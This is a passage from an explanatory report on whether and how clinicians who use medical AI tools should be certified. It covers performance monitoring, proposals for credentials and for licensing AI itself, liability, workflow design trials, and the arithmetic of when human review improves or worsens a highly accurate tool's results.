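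Adenomas are much more common, but individual results still vary a lot by chance. One experienced doctor in the Norwegian study found polyps in 36.1% of 216 procedures before AI and 28.5% of 260 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 16-point fall to a 1-point rise. A centre would need roughly 800 of one doctor's colonoscopies from before AI and 800 from afterwards to reliably detect a drop as large as the Polish one.

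A running total can give an earlier warning. This method is called cumulative summation, and the Japanese study used a version of it. If a doctor normally finds adenomas in 28% of patients, the centre adds 0.28 for each patient without one and subtracts 0.72 for each patient with one. The total stays near zero on average while the doctor's rate stays the same. If the rate falls to 22%, the total rises by about 6 per 100 patients. Chance typically moves it by about 4 over 100 patients, so the decline is hard to see at first. After 400 patients, the total has risen by about 24, while chance typically moves it by about 8.

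Such warnings can be false, so the employer should give a test on archived cases before withdrawing anyone's certificate. It should also look at colleagues' results. If everyone gets worse just after an update, the employer should check the new version first. If results fall only in a clinic with new patients, the setting is a more likely cause. If one radiologist does worse than before on archived cases with the aid switched off, while colleagues' results stay steady, that person probably needs more unaided practice.

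## Should certification be required, and by whom?

Employers can require certification sooner than legislators or professional boards can, because they know which tools their staff use and already decide who may use them. But a certification exam is worth paying for only if operators can improve on the tool's results. If a tool is right in 97 of 100 cases, an operator who corrects all three errors but wrongly overrules four correct answers makes the results worse.

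### The surgeons' proposal

In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) argue for credentials tied to specific AI tools. They argue that a new instrument mainly requires surgeons to train their hands, whereas an AI tool requires them to know its limits, recognize biased output and decide when to overrule it. Because surgeons often can't see how a model reached its answer, Hashimoto and colleagues think experience with AI depends less on repeated practice than on certified training in the tool's known failures and proper uses.

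They are probably right that unguided practice teaches little, since surgeons who never find out which outputs were wrong can't learn from them. But the spacecraft experiment suggested that hearing about failures is a poor substitute for practising with them, so a certificate for attending a lecture on failures would not be worth much.

#### Consent and the missing certificate

The white paper also makes a legal argument. Before patients agree to an operation, the surgeon must explain its risks and the alternatives. Hashimoto and colleagues think surgeons should also disclose their training and experience with any AI they plan to use. If hospitals required a certificate, that disclosure would become a yes or no. A surgeon who didn't disclose lacking the certificate might have breached informed consent if the AI then caused harm, even if the surgeon operated with normal care.

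Suppose an AI tool outlines the bile duct incorrectly during gallbladder surgery, and the surgeon follows the outline, as a reasonable colleague might, and cuts the duct. The patient would struggle to prove negligence. By the white paper's argument, she could instead claim that she agreed to the operation without knowing that her surgeon was not certified to use the tool.

Hashimoto and colleagues cite no court decision for this step, and they acknowledge that formal precedent on liability for surgical AI is scarce. The argument also works only after certification becomes normal. If no surgeon has a certificate, a patient can't learn anything about her own surgeon from the lack of one. The argument is therefore a prediction about what a requirement might do, and it doesn't show that a duty exists now.

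It is also unclear whether the missing certificate caused any harm, since a certified surgeon might have followed the same outline. The patient might say she would have chosen someone else, which is believable if a certified surgeon was available nearby, but much less so if she needed emergency surgery at night.

As the earlier pass-rate calculations show, an exam of practical length passes some weak operators and fails some good ones, so a certificate is not the "objective, binary confirmation of competence" that the white paper describes. A patient whose surgeon is certified has some evidence that the surgeon is competent, but can't be sure.

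Hashimoto and colleagues expect certification to reduce legal risk for surgeons and hospitals. Lower risk would encourage them to adopt it, but also to prefer an easy exam. The better reason to require certification is that a demanding exam might prevent injuries to patients.

### Certificates that already exist

The American Board of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (ABAIM), which clinicians and data scientists founded in 2020, certifies individuals. Its exam has 100 questions and lasts two hours, according to the course description from CHOC, a children's hospital in California. A two-day review course is open to anyone, including executives and high school students.

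The American Board of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine's exam tests knowledge, so someone could pass it without ever having accepted or rejected an AI tool's output on a patient. In Healthcare Innovation's *American Board of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Provides Training, Certification* (2021), co-founder Orest Boyko said the certificate shows "that people have learned the basic concepts of AI", and his co-founder Anthony Chang compared this to being conversational in a language.

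The founders said certificate holders had used it to change their organizations or find new jobs. They cited no study of patient outcomes. They also hoped to develop a full board certification for clinicians, which was still an aim in a 2025 AIMed event listing.

In 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary AI certification. It certifies whole organizations and doesn't validate individual AI products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Digital Health Insights reports that assessors look at how well an organization handles areas such as staff education, governance and the monitoring of tools.

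The programme grew out of *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), guidance by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). Under the guidance, hospitals should at a minimum define and document how users will get information about a tool and training for their role. They should also consider which tools require training before launch and which require regular training. The guidance includes no tests of users' knowledge or performance, so a hospital could follow it with a good training plan and still have radiologists who accept most false alerts.

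The certification had no record of patient outcomes when it launched. Researchers could study its effect by comparing certified hospitals with similar uncertified ones, though hospitals that volunteer for it may already be safer.

### Who should issue a certificate?

Four kinds of organization could check operators: a government, a professional board, an employer or a course provider.

| Option | Cost | Speed | Portability | Places short of specialists |
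|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal licence | High, because it needs a public exam and enforcement | Slow | Valid across a state or country | May leave nobody allowed to use the tool |
| Professional board's certificate | Fees and study time for candidates, exam development for the board | Usually slow | Valid wherever employers recognize the board | May exclude nurses and general doctors |
| Employer's credential | Staff time and a set of archived cases | Possibly months | Usually lost when the person changes jobs | Flexible, but the employer may lack examiners |
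| Voluntary course | Low for the employer | Available immediately | Easy to show to a new employer, but weak evidence of skill | Easy to reach online |

A legal licence would give patients the same minimum standard everywhere, but it could take years to introduce. Nationwide testing of the people who read Pap smears began 17 years after the legislation for it, and an AI tool could go through dozens of versions in that time.

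Professional boards have the expertise to write a good exam and can change it without new legislation, but they tend to move carefully. Kaufman, Canon and Wagner, who lead the American Board of Radiology, write in *AI Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Medical Specialty Boards* (2026) that people generally expect boards to "stay the course". Their board's recent review of how AI might affect its certification process covered the use of AI in running exams but not larger changes in clinical practice, such as algorithms that read images independently.

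A board certificate in AI might resemble the existing one in clinical informatics, the use of information systems in health care. For that certificate, doctors must already hold a specialty certificate and then take a one-day multiple-choice exam, according to the American Medical Informatics Association. A similar AI certificate would be portable, but it would exclude nurses, and multiple-choice questions wouldn't show whether a doctor notices a false alert.

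Courses are the easiest option to buy. The American College of Preventive Medicine (ACPM) offers an online AI course with a final exam for $715 for non-members. At that price, a department with 12 doctors would pay $8,580, probably less than it would cost to build its own exam. However, the department would still not know how the doctors perform with the department's own AI tool.

An employer can test exactly that, respond to an update within weeks, and include nurses, technicians and anyone else who uses the tool. But it is judging its own staff, and the next employer may not recognize its certificate. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that hospitals look to specialty societies for guidance on training and credentials, much as they already combine their own checks with board certification.

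A professional society could maintain the cases and the exam for each widely used tool, while each hospital decides who may use the tool there. A radiologist who moved to a hospital with the same version of the tool could keep her exam result and would need only a briefing on the new patients and workflow.

#### A clinic without a specialist

A strict requirement can do harm where nobody has passed the exam. For example, a doctor at a remote clinic might make the right decision in 75% of cases alone and 89.5% with an AI tool, like the weaker operator in the first section's worked example.

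If training made her as good as the better operator in that example, she would reach 92.5%. Certification would therefore add three percentage points, while banning her from using the tool until she passed would subtract 14.5 during the wait. Each month of waiting would cancel almost five months of the improvement.

The clinic could let her use the tool while she trains, with a specialist elsewhere reviewing the cases where she overrules it and a sample of those where she agrees with it. This wouldn't suit every task, because a colleague may have time to correct a wrong decision about a skin rash but not a wrong cut during surgery.

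### Licensing the AI instead

Testing a tool once could protect the patients of everyone who uses it, not just those of one operator who passed an exam. Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra therefore proposed in 2025 that regulators license generative AI much as they license clinicians. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarizes their plan.

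An AI system would take exams equivalent to the national boards, then complete a supervised "residency" at approved health systems. Its licence would specify what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow. The system would take updated tests every year, and a board could demand changes or suspend its licence. The public could look up disciplined models in a database.

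The annual tests and the board's powers address problems that an operator's exam can't, such as a model that gets worse for everyone. But an exam for the AI measures only how the AI performs alone. The residency could measure how people and AI perform together, though results from health systems with AI expertise may not apply to a small hospital.

Bressman and colleagues would also keep the operator. Each function would come with guidance on how closely a clinician should supervise it. For higher-risk functions, the clinician and the institution would be liable for harm, with liability shifting to the developer as the AI became more independent. The clinicians who supervised the riskiest functions would therefore benefit most from good training.

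#### A provider or a function?

A competing plan would go further by letting states license companies to deliver care through AI, including AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a person supervising each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, describes the plan, which is a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a US policy group. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed one.

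A company would start with a two-year provisional licence and get a full one once its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state didn't decide on the provisional application within 90 days, the company would get the provisional licence automatically, based on its own sworn statement, and its AI could start treating patients with less outside checking than a laboratory technician gets before running a blood test.

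The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, also uses the word "licensure", but to mean permission to use an AI system in a defined clinical role. It rejects licensing AI to practise medicine, and its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI".

Bihorac points out that a medical board can examine a doctor, discipline them and ask them to explain a decision. A state can fine a company or withdraw its licence, but the company's software makes the decision. A regulator can, however, test software on thousands of cases before it treats anyone, which is impossible with a doctor. Regulators could use such tests to license software for one function, while a person remains responsible for the patient.

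Utah became the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, and its medical board wants the pilot halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). Certifying operators can't make such a service safer, because it has no operator and nobody reviews the decision before the patient receives it.

### Who is liable when a clinician misses the error?

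Critics think a clinician who reviews AI output is often a weak safeguard. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a US legal rule, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that this rule shields developers and makes clinicians liable for failures they have little ability to detect. LLMs make such failures harder to catch because their fluent writing can get in the way of checking. The article would base liability on how far a system operates without meaningful human review, and a doctor's signature alone would not count as such review.

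*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama case in which a patient died after care that involved software for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The agreement assigned responsibility to the doctors without improving their ability to catch the software's errors.

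In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It wants hospitals and other organizations that require staff to use a particular product to be held responsible for harmful errors. It argues that doctors shouldn't have to be responsible for preventing AI from harming patients when they have little control over how others develop and deploy the tool, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

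The AMA represents the doctors who would benefit from this protection. If doctors faced no liability for accepting bad advice, they would have less reason to check it. But Nonalgorithmic notes that the AMA would still hold them responsible for judgement they can meaningfully exercise. Courts would then have to decide which errors a doctor could reasonably have caught.

Exam results could help with that. Malpractice law compares a surgeon with a reasonably competent colleague. Suppose an exam includes a wrong outline of the bile duct and 95% of surgeons reject it. A surgeon who accepts a similar outline during an operation has probably been careless. If only 10% reject it, the surgeon did what most colleagues would have done, and the developer is in a better position to prevent the next injury. The comparison would need to allow for people being more alert in an exam.

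Overruling the AI may not protect a doctor either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public judged cases where AI recommended a departure from standard care. Doctors who rejected the advice were no safer from blame when the patient was harmed.

A certificate could weaken a clinician's legal position, because a developer could present it as proof that the clinician knew how the tool fails. This would be unfair if the hospital had allowed only thirty seconds per case. A hospital that requires certification should therefore record and provide the working conditions that the exam assumed, such as time to look at the image again.

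### Changing the tool or the workflow

Developers can prevent some errors without teaching operators anything. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a tool trained on patients with Crohn's disease. A certified doctor might still use it on someone with ulcerative colitis, a similar condition, and get a wrong answer. Hashimoto and colleagues want developers to build in limits that stop such misuse.

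A limit built into the software applies to every user from the day it is installed, and nobody has to remember it. But it works only if the patient's record is correct. If the record says Crohn's disease and the patient actually has ulcerative colitis, the software won't prevent the mistake, and the only remaining protection is a doctor who doubts the diagnosis.

The order in which the person and the AI work also matters. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The AI and the doctor each analysed a written case. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticized each diagnosis. The AI went first for 27 doctors and second for the other 43.

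Doctors scored 75% using only conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion, and 85% when it gave the first. An earlier trial of ordinary GPT-4, with the same cases and scoring, had found almost no benefit. Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the difference, which is plausible, but the two trials were run at different times with different doctors. The 75% is also based on the second-opinion group's answers before they saw the AI's, so some of their improvement may have come from answering again.

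On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors scored 8.9 percentage points higher when the AI gave its answer first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This result counts against the advice to record an unaided first reading. One likely explanation is that this AI was usually right, so doctors gained by starting from its answer. Starting from a worse tool's answer would lower their scores.

Another explanation is that the AI's second opinion wasn't independent. In the 58 cases Everett and colleagues checked, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The AI may have been repeating what the doctor told it. A developer could fix this by hiding the doctor's answer from the AI until it has produced its own, which would be easier than training every doctor to discount the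 AI's agreement.

People still need to be tested after a tool is redesigned. After seeing the AI's second opinion, doctors improved their diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The Lahore nudge trial also found that a better screen helps doctors who are already trained. A hospital should probably fix the screen first and then test the people who use it, because an exam on a badly designed tool partly measures the design.

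### AI alone compared with clinicians using it

Certifying a doctor to supervise an AI makes sense only if the supervision adds something. Three trials on written cases allow a comparison.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier GPT-4 trial | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Lahore access trial, GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | About 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% |
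| Everett and colleagues, AI first | No separate group | 85% | 87% |

In all three trials, AI helped doctors at least a little, but the AI alone had the highest score. The gap in Everett and colleagues' trial was small enough to be due to chance. That doesn't prove the doctors matched the AI, since a trial with 70 doctors could easily miss a small difference.

All these models are now old. A better model would probably score higher alone, leaving doctors fewer errors to correct and more right answers they could wrongly change. The Lahore doctors did beat GPT-4o in some cases, but they had difficulty knowing when to trust their own view.

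The trials also leave out much of what doctors do, because someone had already examined each patient and written down the relevant facts. At a real appointment, a doctor may notice that a patient is confused about her medicines or is hiding her pain, and an AI that reads only the notes would miss this. So the results are better evidence about using AI to check a diagnosis from a complete record than about using it to replace the doctor.

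### When the tool is right 97% of the time

Under the accuracy formula in the first section, an operator improves on the tool only if (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) is greater than *au*.

Suppose a tool is right 97% of the time (*a* = 0.97) and its operator rejects 5% of its right outputs (*u* = 0.05). In 1,000 cases, the tool makes 30 errors, and the operator rejects about 49 of the 970 right outputs. Even if she catches all 30 errors (*o* = 0), accuracy drops from 97% to about 95% because she loses more right answers than she gains.

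Rearranging the condition gives the highest under-reliance rate at which an operator still breaks even:

*u* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) / *a*

| Tool's accuracy | Operator catches every error | Catches 80% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 97% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Operators this restrained may be rare. The tutors who judged praise rejected 20.6% of GPT-4's correct labels. At that rate, even tutors who caught every error would improve accuracy only if the tool was right less than 83% of the time.

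For very accurate tools, then, an exam should give at least as much weight to wrongly rejected outputs as to missed errors. This requires a long exam. An operator who catches 80% of the errors of a 97% accurate tool has to reject fewer than 2.5% of its correct outputs. An examiner would need to see her accept about 119 correct outputs in a row to be 95% confident of this. An operator who rejects only 1% of correct outputs should pass, but would do so only 30% of the time.

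#### Reviewing fewer cases

A hospital can often do better by changing which cases the operator sees. Suppose the tool makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases, and it can flag the 100 cases where its confidence is lowest, which include 20 of those errors. An operator who reviews only those 100 cases, catching 70% of errors and rejecting 5% of correct outputs, would correct 14 errors and change four correct outputs to wrong ones. Accuracy would rise from 97% to 98%.

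If the same operator reviewed all 1,000 cases, she would correct 21 errors but change about 49 right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy would fall to about 94%. Her skill is the same in both arrangements, so a certificate for this tool should cover the uncertain cases, and the exam should use such cases. Her under-reliance may be higher on hard cases, but her review would lower accuracy there only if she rejected more than 17.5% of the right outputs.

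However, nobody sees the other ten errors. This may be acceptable for sorting appointment requests but unacceptable for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

#### Errors that do unequal harm

The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If an operator catches 21 errors and makes 48.5 right answers wrong, she does more good than harm only if the errors she catches are, on average, more than about 2.3 times as harmful as the ones she introduces. That could easily be true if she catches missed cancers and her own mistakes lead only to extra scans, but not if she dismisses correct cancer alerts.

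A hospital could limit when operators may overrule an AI tool on their own. For example, a radiologist might be free to recall a woman the tool had cleared, but need a colleague's agreement before dismissing a strong alert. The certification exam could then set a strict limit on dismissed alerts and a looser one on extra recalls.

#### Unfamiliar cases

The tool's 97% accuracy is an average over the cases its developer tested. Suppose a new scanner produces images on which the tool is right only 80% of the time. The same operator would raise accuracy on those images to 90%, so her supervision would be very useful.

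But reviewing every case all year to guard against such a problem would improve the overall result only if unfamiliar cases made up more than about 22% of her work. It would be better to check the tool regularly on cases with known answers and bring in full review when its accuracy falls. A single unusual case is harder to plan for, because the tool may give a wrong answer with high confidence. An exam should include a few such cases and give credit to operators who notice that the patient is unlike those the tool was tested on.

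#### Accountability without checking every case

Patients may reasonably want a person to be accountable for a decision even when that person doesn't make it more accurate. The formula gives this accountability no value. But someone can be accountable for how a hospital uses a tool without approving each output.

Hashimoto and colleagues recommend that a senior official oversee a hospital's AI tools and remove those that perform badly. They also suggest a role in daily care like that of a clinical pharmacist, who monitors how doctors use drugs throughout a hospital. For a very accurate tool, people in these roles may need certification more than the doctors who receive its outputs.

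Their exam might instead give a candidate three months of records in which the tool's accuracy falls sharply for patients from one clinic while overall accuracy barely changes. To pass, the candidate would have to find the decline, suspend the tool at that clinic, tell the developer and identify the patients whose cases need review.
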